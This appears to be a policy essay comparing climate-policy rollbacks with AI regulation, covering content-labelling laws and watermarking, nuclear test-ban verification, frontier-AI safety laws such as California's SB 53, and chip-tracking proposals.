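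In 2025 the Texas Senate passed three bills that would have made wind and solar harder to build. One would have required half of new generating capacity to come from sources, other than batteries, that operators can turn on at will. All three died in the House after landowners, business groups and energy companies objected. Cheap solar power had created a constituency strong enough to defend building more of it, even in a state that strongly supports oil and gas. But ranchers who lease land to solar farms had little reason to demand a limit on gas.

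### Explanations of the backlash

High energy prices in 2022 are an obvious cause of the rollbacks because they left European households poorer and more wary of new charges, but expensive gas also makes heat pumps and electric cars more attractive, as the German heating survey of early 2022 suggested. When the war on Iran disrupted fuel supplies in 2026, Germany's industry federation warned that the conflict showed the danger of depending on oil and gas, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's heating policy saga*. Parliament still relaxed the heating law two months later.

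Higher interest rates hurt clean equipment in particular, because it usually costs more to buy and less to run. Suppose a heat pump costs €20,000 after subsidies, a gas boiler costs €10,000, and a household borrows the money for 15 years. At 1.5% interest, the heat pump adds about €750 a year to loan payments compared with the boiler. At 5%, it adds about €965, so the household has to save more on fuel to break even. Rates can't explain the whole backlash, because the larger European reversals came after the European Central Bank had halved its main rate between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

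Party identity best explains the American repeals, which almost every Republican voted for and every Democrat voted against. It also matters in Brussels, where the centre-right EPP Group presented the November vote on cars as a kept promise. It explains less elsewhere. A Liberal prime minister ended Canada's consumer carbon charge, and Germany's Social Democrats voted to replace a heating law they had helped to pass. British Conservatives adopted the net-zero target that their successors in the party now attack. In these countries, parties changed position after opponents had campaigned on the cost of the policies, much as Lega campaigned on the cost of Milan's car ban.

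Fossil fuel companies stood to gain from most of the reversals and lobbied for several. Transport & Environment blames intense lobbying by the car and fuel industries for the weaker European car rule. But most of these companies had opposed the restrictions when governments first adopted them, so lobbying alone doesn't explain why the companies succeeded after 2023. They probably benefited from voters' concern about prices and from new governments more willing to listen.

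The last explanation is that the success of clean technology gave opponents of the American credits an argument against them, that a mature industry should not need them. This is at least partly right for wind and solar farms. Electric cars were less ready to do without the credits. Their share of new American car sales roughly halved in the months after their credit ended, although some of the drop was because buyers had rushed to buy before the deadline.

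The argument is less convincing because governments have not followed the sequencing theory's recommendation to replace subsidies with restrictions. Germany reduced both together. Along with the new heating law, parliament tied heat pump subsidies more closely to income, to save more than €2 billion by 2030. According to BL2020's *Germany* (2026), the revised terms took effect on 21 July. The German Heat Pump Association said that clean heating would now need cheaper electricity and higher carbon prices to remain attractive, but the EU had just postponed a carbon price that would have helped.

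### Were policies trimmed or abolished?

Defenders of climate policy reply that governments mostly trimmed their policies and abolished few. The European cases largely support them. The EU still plans to charge for emissions from heating and road fuel, and even the weakest proposed car rule would make about 70% of new cars electric. But Canada abolished its consumer carbon charge, Germany dropped its requirement that new heating systems use at least 65% renewable energy, and the United States removed every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. The Sabin Center's *One Year of Trump 2.0* (2026) counted 304 American actions to weaken or end climate measures in the president's first year back in office.

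Oxford University's *Climate policy strengthens globally despite unprecedented contestation* (2025) reports on a survey of laws and regulations in 37 major countries, which found new and stronger policies across the world, especially in Asia and emerging markets, even as the United States rolled back its own. Altiorem's *Oxford climate policy monitor* gives the total as 692 policies, more than a fifth of them adopted since 2024. About three-quarters of the new ones came from Africa, Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the Middle East.

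Rules on disclosure, company transition plans and carbon credits grew fastest. These may lead to emission cuts later, but publishing emissions costs a company much less than reducing them, so the number of climate policies can rise while restrictions on emissions get weaker.

The OECD's stringency index, by contrast, had almost stopped rising by 2024. In the latest edition, the OECD attributes the slowdown to lost momentum and says the pandemic and the economic crisis can no longer explain it. These figures end before the American repeals.

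A count for 2025 is much more negative. Eco-Business' *As COP30 approaches, US policy reversals are slowing global climate momentum* reports that the forecasting group Inevitable Policy Response found 7.5% fewer supportive policies than in 2024 and 575% more that slowed or reversed progress. The United States accounted for 70% of the reversals, but the other 30% were still about twice the 2024 worldwide total, because a 575% increase means 6.75 times as many. The 2024 total was probably small, but the retreat in 2025 clearly extended beyond the United States.

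Some of the reversals may not last. According to LSE (2026), about 20% of the climate lawsuits filed in the United States in 2025 tried to stop rollbacks or funding freezes, compared with 13% during the first Trump administration. If a court restored the endangerment finding, a future government would have the legal basis for new vehicle limits, but only Congress could bring back the tax credits.

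## Labelling laws for AI-generated content

Labelling laws are the AI rules that look most like the hopeful version of the climate story, in which a technical solution gets cheap and governments then make it compulsory. They are a mild restriction, because companies can still generate as many images, videos or articles as they like, as long as somebody marks the results as AI-generated.

Two tools make large-scale labelling possible. Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file that shows where the content came from and how people have edited it. A watermark is a signal built into the content that software can detect but people normally cannot. If the claim about cheap technology holds here, these tools should already have worked well when governments began requiring them.

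### How signed metadata works

The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded in February 2021. The coalition published its first full specification in January 2022.

When an AI system produces an image, the company's software writes a short record of which system made it and when. It also calculates a hash, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The company signs the record and the hash with a secret key. An organisation that has checked the company's identity issues a certificate linking the key to the company's name.

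To check the image, other software recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. If they match, the image has not changed since the company signed it. The software also confirms the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted organisations. A sample result in OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, lists the signer, the model and the time of creation, and rates the record "trusted". If someone edits the image in a program that supports the standard, the program adds its own signed entry.

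A valid signature shows who made the record, but not that the record or the picture is accurate. If the metadata is missing, there is nothing to check, and the file looks like one that never had any. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's technical paper on its image watermark, notes that metadata often disappears by accident. Many websites discard it when they process uploads.

### How watermarks work

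A watermark can survive the loss of a file's metadata. Google introduced its watermark, SynthID, in 2023, according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create*. For images, a program called an encoder slightly changes the finished picture, and a matching decoder looks for the pattern of changes. This works with any image generator because the encoder doesn't depend on how the generator made the picture.

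Text has no pixels to adjust, so the signal has to go in while the AI system is writing. A language model chooses one word (or part of a word) at a time from a list of likely candidates. In a method that researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, a secret key splits the candidates into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Google's watermark for text is a more elaborate version of the same idea. A detector with the key counts the words from the favoured halves and calculates

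z = (k − n/2) / (√n/2)

where n is the number of words and k is the number from the favoured halves. Ordinary writing should score close to zero. If 140 words out of 200 come from the favoured halves, z is about 5.7, which would happen by chance about once in 100 million texts. If 14 words out of 20 do, the proportion is the same but z is only 1.8, and about 6% of ordinary texts would score at least as high.

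Text watermarks therefore need long passages and some freedom in word choice. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the EU's final guidelines exempt short outputs, translations and source code from marking, and these requirements may be one reason.

Companies increasingly use metadata and watermarks together. OpenAI puts both in its images, because metadata can carry more detail and a watermark is more likely to last.

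### Adoption, cost and accuracy

Marking AI-generated content is common among the largest companies. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026. Nvidia began supporting Google's SynthID watermark in 2025, and OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs followed in 2026. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* (2026). The same article says the makers of many other image tools have little incentive to mark their output.

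Companies say little about what marking costs, but it must be cheap per file. Google has marked 100 billion images and videos, which would have cost $1 billion at even one cent each. The C2PA standard is free to use, though a company still has to build it into its products.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS tested the detectors that AI companies offer the public. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that only one recognised every image its own company's AI tool had made. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU 2026) describes a Reuters test in July in which Meta's detector missed some images made by Meta's own AI after a common edit. Meta said the detector was still a preview.

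Most of these detectors recognise only their own company's marks, so a fact-checker may have to try several. Marks can also fade through ordinary use, people can remove them on purpose, and a genuine photo can end up with a false AI mark.

### What the laws require

The table lists the main labelling laws and their status in December 2026.

| Place | In force since | Who has to act | Main duties |
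|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | AI services and online platforms | Visible labels and hidden metadata; platforms check for marks and label what they find |
| South Korea | 22 January 2026 | AI companies | Tell users that AI made the content; label deepfakes clearly |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Services that create content and social media companies | Visible labels and lasting metadata; large platforms ask users to declare AI content and check their answers |
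| EU | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for existing systems | AI providers and professional users | Hidden marks; visible labels on deepfakes and some news text |
| California | 2 August 2026 | AI providers | Hidden marks in images, video and audio; a free checking tool |

The EU's rules are in Article 50 of its AI Act. Providers, the companies that offer AI systems, must mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The labelling duty does not apply to someone who posts a deepfake purely as a private individual.

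These rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. A wider package of changes to the AI Act gave systems already on the market four more months to add hidden marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The extension ended on 2 December, and BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported that day that the duty had taken effect. Companies that break it risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

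A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) dates the final version to 10 June 2026, less than two months before the deadline. Providers who sign the code must mark most content in at least two ways, normally with signed metadata and a watermark. They must also offer a free way to check content and, by February 2027, make their detectors work together so that people don't have to try each one.

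California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. A second law, in October 2025, delayed the Act's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from 2027, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). A third law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the Act now covers any generative AI system open to the public in California, whereas it previously covered only those with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 also dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label.

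Other governments have softened their rules too. India dropped a proposal that labels cover at least 10% of an image, and South Korea promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year. But similar laws are still spreading. Utah has one, and Washington State's takes effect in February 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*.

### Did the laws follow mature tools?

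| Date | Tools and promises | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Companies found C2PA | |
| April 2021 | | First draft of the EU AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes |
| January 2022 | First C2PA specification | |
| January 2023 | | China requires AI services to mark synthetic content |
| July 2023 | Seven American AI companies promise watermarks or provenance records | |
| August 2023 | Google launches SynthID | |
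| August–September 2024 | | EU AI Act enters into force; California passes its Act |
| September 2025 | | China's detailed labelling rules take effect |
| May 2026 | OpenAI adopts SynthID | |
| June 2026 | | EU publishes its final code of practice |
| August 2026 | | EU and California duties begin |

The first EU draft came two months after C2PA's founding, when the coalition had no specification. The draft didn't depend on one, because it only required people who used AI to make deepfakes to say so, which they could do in a caption. Negotiators added a requirement for hidden marks in later talks, which ended in December 2023. By then both main tools existed, so lawmakers could at least point to something that providers might use.

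More than seven months before Google launched SynthID, China's "deep synthesis" rules required AI services to mark the content they generated.

The tools were still immature when the duties began. The EU requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but the code acknowledges that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for content that people may share online (DLA Piper, 2026). The first draft of the code had already called for several layers of marking for much the same reason (Cooley, *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*, 2025). In California, a June 2026 legislative analysis called watermarking a technology "in its infancy" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1000*, 2026).

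Lawmakers dealt with this problem by qualifying the requirements. According to the European Commission, the four requirements apply only "as far as technically feasible", taking into account cost and the state of the art. California requires hidden marks to the extent "technically feasible", and India's rules on metadata have a similar qualification. In 1970, by contrast, the US Congress set numerical limits on car exhaust that no device on sale could meet.

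Such wording lets a government legislate early, and the duty gets stricter as the tools improve, much as a fixed carbon price leads to deeper emission cuts as clean technology gets cheaper. Unlike a carbon price, however, the duty depends on somebody deciding what is feasible, and the companies usually know more about that than the regulator does.

Existing tools shaped the details of the rules. The EU code describes signed metadata without naming C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says no other technology fits the description. In California, Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the 2024 law, argued for SB 1000 partly because the leading tools had changed and the law no longer described them accurately.

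SB 1000 also gives the best support for the claim that easier compliance leads to wider rules. It lets AI companies send users to somebody else's checking tool instead of building their own, and it extends the duty to small companies. However, the groups that supported this extension talked about protecting consumers, not about lower costs.

Public alarm explains the decision to legislate better than the state of the tools does. The committee's case for regulation begins with fake sexual images of schoolgirls, election disinformation and scams, including one in Hong Kong in which a deepfake video call cost a company $25.6 million. The Dais' *Human or AI* also reports that 82% of Canadian residents surveyed in 2024 wanted platforms to label synthetic media. Labels have no visible cost for these people, unlike a new boiler or a charge on petrol.

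Low costs probably helped keep opposition weak. The California Senate passed SB 1000 by 33 votes to 1, and the committee had no opposition on file. TechNet, a technology industry association, praised the bill for favouring hidden marks over visible labels, which it called unfeasible. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to that change because visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. The industry had thus got rid of the visible labels it disliked while accepting the hidden marks its tools could handle.

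### Did the laws push companies to adopt the tools?

Google launched SynthID about three years before the EU and California duties began, so those duties can't have been the immediate reason. The launch came five weeks after the White House announced the voluntary promises of July 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The promises and the prospect of regulation may both have influenced Google, as expected limits on CFCs influenced chemical companies.

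The timing of later decisions suggests more legal influence. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*, published in May 2026, announced that the company was adding SynthID to its images and previewed a public checking tool. Meta and TikTok released public detectors that summer. Indicator found that some companies publicly committed to watermarking only after the California and EU laws applied. But the EBU suggests that the American midterm elections in November may also have influenced the companies, and Meta named AI transparency as one of its election priorities.

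Public detectors are probably the clearest effect of the laws. A company can use a watermark internally without letting anyone else check for it, and has little commercial reason to build a free tool that shows where its watermarks fail. But in August 2026, Indicator examined 13 large providers with enough users for California's requirement to apply, and 7 appeared to have no dedicated public detector.

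About 190 organisations had signed the EU code by the end of July 2026. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the 95 now listed under the section for providers (European Commission, 2026). The image generator Midjourney isn't on the list, though the law applies to it.

Google signed the EU AI Act Code of Practice with reservations. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) warned against more regulatory complexity while technical solutions "are still evolving" and said that too many labels could confuse people. Meta made a similar complaint, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). Both companies have some of the best marking technology, and even they evidently saw the rules as more than a formality.

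### What people see on social media

A hidden mark helps ordinary viewers only if a platform reads it and shows them a label. Large platforms promised in 2024 to do this. Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and published the results in October 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest did best with images, at 55%.

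Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first test.

Some of these failures come from companies using different methods. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI tool that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, because Meta records their AI origin in a metadata field that those platforms apparently don't read. In other cases the platform reads the mark but shows users nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms sometimes use the data only internally.

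Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, said that platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA immediately and "simply need the will to prioritize it". David Evan Harris, who helped write the California law, took the results as proof that voluntary commitments don't work. The numbers support that conclusion, though he has an obvious interest in it.

Both audits came before the EU and California duties began, so they measure voluntary practice. The new laws may not change the results much at first, because they mostly apply to the companies that generate content. Under the EU guidelines, a platform that only hosts other people's content does not have to label it, though the Commission strongly encourages platforms to do so. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to let users inspect provenance information, according to *California's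 Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office.

Viewers may not pay much attention to the labels either. During 29 days in October 2024, people saw AI labels on more than 360 million items on Facebook alone, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*. Across all of Meta's apps, they interacted with the labels on nearly 6 million items, less than 2% of those labelled. Some people presumably noticed a label without tapping it.

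### Cheap marks and deceptive content

The law barely binds a company that already marked everything it generated, though it does bind companies that had put off marking or had never offered a detector. But these laws are meant to stop people from being deceived, and that depends mainly on unmarked content.

Suppose 20 of every 100 images on a platform are AI-generated, and 14 of those come from companies that mark their output. If the platform labels 67% of those 14, the best rate in the March audit, about 9 images carry a label. About 11 of the other 91 are AI-generated, so an unlabelled image still has a 12% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 20% if there were no labels. At Instagram's labelling rate of 14%, the chance would be over 18%.

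Labels could even do harm if viewers take an unlabelled image to be real. Becker gave this as a reason to revise California's law, saying that visible labels imply that everything else is authentic. The risk is greatest with deliberate fakes, because someone who wants to deceive can choose a tool that adds no marks. The law can do little when the tool's maker is anonymous or abroad. California also requires AI companies to act if they know that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules, but not to monitor what licensees do with their systems.

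Emission limits have less of this weakness. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a rule that covers only willing companies still helps in proportion to their emissions. The companies that can most easily comply with labelling laws are often not the source of the worst content. Their labels still help catch honest mistakes, such as when someone shares a realistic AI picture without knowing where it came from, and make deception harder for people who use only the best-known tools.

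Marking genuine content could come closer to achieving the aim. From 2028, California will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer signed records for the pictures people take. A newspaper that wants readers to trust its photos has good reason to keep these records intact, whereas someone who fakes a photo wants to remove any mark that identifies it as fake.

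## Verification and safety tools as a route to other AI rules

Labels on AI-generated content are cheap, but they can't keep AI chips from a banned buyer or stop an AI system from helping someone build a weapon. Rules on those problems place a heavier burden on companies and states, and the tools for complying with them are less developed. Better tools might make such rules easier to adopt, depending partly on what the tools do.

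| What the technology does | Pollution example | AI example | Obstacle it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the harmful product | Solar power instead of coal | Few clear cases | Customers would have to go without |
| Lowers the cost of complying | A filter on a power station's chimney | Software that blocks dangerous requests | Companies call the rule too costly or impossible |
| Makes breaches visible | Seismometers that detect nuclear tests | Checks on where chips are | Companies or states fear that rivals will cheat |

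Most AI safety tools lower the cost of complying or make breaches visible. Few replace the harmful product, because the ability that makes a model dangerous is often the one customers want. Knowledge that helps a model design a vaccine can also help it design a pathogen. A developer can block dangerous requests, but filtering software uses computing power and sometimes blocks legitimate users. A model trained without the riskiest biological data might replace a dangerous one, but only for customers who don't need that knowledge.

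The closest climate comparison is therefore the pollution-control equipment that Lovely and Popp studied, not solar power. Like that equipment, cheap AI safeguards are unlikely to make rules unnecessary, but companies have less commercial reason to develop them than to develop a substitute.

### The test ban of 1963

Verification means checking whether a company or state follows a rule, and the ability to verify can determine what a rule covers. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where each side could detect the other's tests from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on how to check for them.

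A well-contained underground explosion releases no radioactive cloud, so from far away the only sign is shaking ground, which an earthquake could also cause. When experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958, they had data from only one such test, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. They planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards, so the ground should first move up at every station, while in an earthquake it should first move down at some stations.

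The method proved unreliable, and new American data made the problem look worse. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that the Soviet Union and China probably had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that looked like 5-kiloton explosions, but the true number turned out to be about zero. Other American researchers calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge cavern.

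Doubtful events would need inspections on the ground. By 1963 President Kennedy wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*. If inspectors chose at random among 300 suspicious events a year, one of which was a secret test, seven inspections would have a 2% chance of finding it and three would have a 1% chance. With only 12 suspicious events, the chances would be 58% and 25%. Better seismology, by reducing the number of suspicious events, can therefore improve the chance of finding a test as much as many extra inspections would.

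By 1962 American research had reduced the estimate for larger events to 10–15 a year, but the two sides still failed to agree. Khrushchev withdrew his offer in July 1963, saying that the West would use inspections for espionage. The American military and weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the partial ban only after Kennedy promised a large underground programme. Richards and Zavales point out that whether a monitoring system is good enough is "ultimately a political question".

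### What better detection changed

Seismologists soon found that they could identify explosions much better by comparing the waves that travel through the deep Earth with those that travel along its surface. When the deep waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger than an explosion's. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963.

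The proposed ban had helped to attract funding for this progress. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received only about $0.7 million a year in national support. A government panel then recommended about $18 million a year for better monitoring, and the government provided the money. As with CFC substitutes, the prospect of a restriction led to better technology.

The technology did not quickly lead to a wider restriction. In the three decades after the talks failed, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The National Academies think the partial ban weakened pressure for a full one, because it ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public. The three governments didn't seriously try to negotiate a full ban again until 1977.

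In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, a limit high enough to avoid the old arguments about verification. In later talks, negotiators largely settled how to verify a full ban, with ten unmanned seismic stations in each country. But American military officers and weapons laboratories still objected, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended any real chance of a treaty.

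Advances in detection helped governments conclude the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The US Senate rejected it three years later. Opponents argued that it would hamper the modernisation of American weapons and that other countries would cheat undetected, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts. The treaty has 179 ratifications but is not in force, because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. Even so, only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century.

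The treaty's monitoring network works better than its negotiators expected, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), but very small explosions may still escape it. In 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out one in June 2020, and the seismic data are inconclusive. An inspection might settle the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. Better instruments have made cheating harder but haven't given the remaining countries enough reason to join.

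### Company safety frameworks and the laws that followed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, before any law required them. In these frameworks, each company identifies dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for them and what safeguards it will add. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks.

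That year California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about AI systems. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53. The table draws on two analyses of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

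| Requirement | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes, before training | Yes, and the company must publish and follow it |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | No, but the plan must cover the use of outside assessors |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But the law sets no safety standard of its own, and a company can weaken its safety framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

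The delay to the audit requirement is good evidence that an immature tool can hold back a rule. In July 2025 the committee proposed annual audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. By September, legislators had dropped the audits to reduce opposition (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). They had also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

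Companies' positions changed less than the bill did. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, then said the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying it would formalise practices that many leading developers already followed. Industry groups still opposed SB 53 or demanded changes, and some of the largest technology companies spent millions on a last campaign against it, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. OpenAI and Meta were more positive after Newsom signed it.

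Existing frameworks probably made SB 53 easier to accept, since the largest developers had already done much of what it requires. The law restricts them little, except that a company that ignores its own published framework now breaks the law.

New York has followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers much the same companies. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a similar Illinois law also starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)). New York also has a new AI oversight office, and in November 2026 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI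 Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The EU went further by imposing binding duties on developers of general-purpose models through its AI Act. A voluntary code of July 2025, separate from the one on labelling, explains how to meet them. For the most powerful models, the code calls for a safety framework and usually outside evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta had published its own safety framework five months earlier but refused to sign, so having one evidently did not make it willing to accept the EU's version of the rule.

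### Checking where chips are

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can ship them through other countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some mechanism for detecting when exported chips are diverted this way. The mechanism could be an inspection, a declaration by the company or a signal from the chip itself.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending the chip a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that chip can't be in China. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster. A smuggler could still extract the key. A smuggler could also disconnect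 the chip, so the government needs a rule for chips that stop replying.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster has an interest in saying so, and he has nothing in writing. If he is right, the industry used doubts about the technology to oppose a rule it disliked for other reasons.

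The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's text, which calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. A tool that works by then could therefore become compulsory, but one that companies have not yet developed might not. Rehman, who writes as a non-expert, also objects that the bill mentions periodic inspections but does not require surprise ones, so owners could hide chips before inspectors arrive.

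The bill's prospects improved in December, when Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the chip bills needed. Congress has not yet passed the defence bill. Another of the chip bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress is therefore considering a stricter export limit before it has a system for tracking chips.

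In this case, export controls came first, and demand for chip tracking arose because people were evading them. Location checks could make the controls harder to evade, but they could also lead to looser controls if officials who can track chips become willing to allow sales to more countries. Location checks also don't show what a chip is computing or who is renting it over the internet.

### Verifying an international agreement

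*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries could check one another's AI development. It concludes that many of the ideal tools are not yet technically feasible, but that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often take their place.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapts a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It draws on interviews with 18 experts and rates possible verification mechanisms on effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, setup speed and cost. It groups the better ones into six layers, which include security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Many of the devices have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

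Large training runs would probably be the easiest activity to check. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would occupy 10,000 chips for about 289 days, or 100,000 chips for about 29 days. That many chips need large buildings and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. But if better methods let developers build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, 1,000 chips could train it in 289 days. An agreement that covered only the largest runs would then have the same weakness as the 1963 treaty, because dangerous work could move where inspectors can't see it.

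Inspections may be able to replace missing verification technology, but secrecy is a bigger obstacle to them than cost. An inspector could learn about a company's methods or a government's military projects, and Khrushchev rejected inspections over the same fear of spying. If 200 data centres each needed ten inspectors costing $300,000 a year each, the total would be $600 million a year, a small fraction of the price of one of the largest AI data centres.

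### Would better tools lead to stricter rules?

The case for first developing these tools rests on the claim that governments won't accept a demanding rule they can't check. Scher and Thiergart hold this view about international agreements, and the 1963 treaty supports it. But governments sometimes adopt rules that are hard to enforce, as the United States did with chip exports.

The argument also holds only if poor tools are a real obstacle to rules now. California's plan to delay audits until 2030 is direct evidence that they can be, though the dispute over chip tracking suggests that opponents can also exaggerate the problem.

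Researchers would then have to produce good tools soon enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expresses optimism that several layers of verification could eventually work together if researchers solve the remaining technical problems. Even with generous funding, seismology took about a decade to reach the standard American officials wanted. AI changes faster than bombs did in the 1960s, so a tool may be out of date by the time it is ready.

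Finally, governments would have to use the tools to tighten their rules. This is the weakest step. Scher and Thiergart say ambitious agreements would need "significant political will". New York Governor Kathy Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards like an AI "kill switch" (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That would resemble the shutdown requirement that California gave up, but so far it is only a suggestion.

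One objection is that a company with a published framework and good safeguards can argue that it needs no law. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A safeguard can also make a company willing to release a more powerful model than it otherwise would, just as a chimney filter can keep a coal plant open. Supporters of laws reply that companies can drop voluntary promises when competition gets harder. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency partly because such rules hold developers to their safety commitments.

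Companies may also support only the rules they already meet. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits this pattern, as does a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 described in the Chinese-language report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google at the hearing would not promise to stop a release automatically if a model failed independent safety tests. All four companies had reportedly lobbied against the RAISE Act before supporting it.

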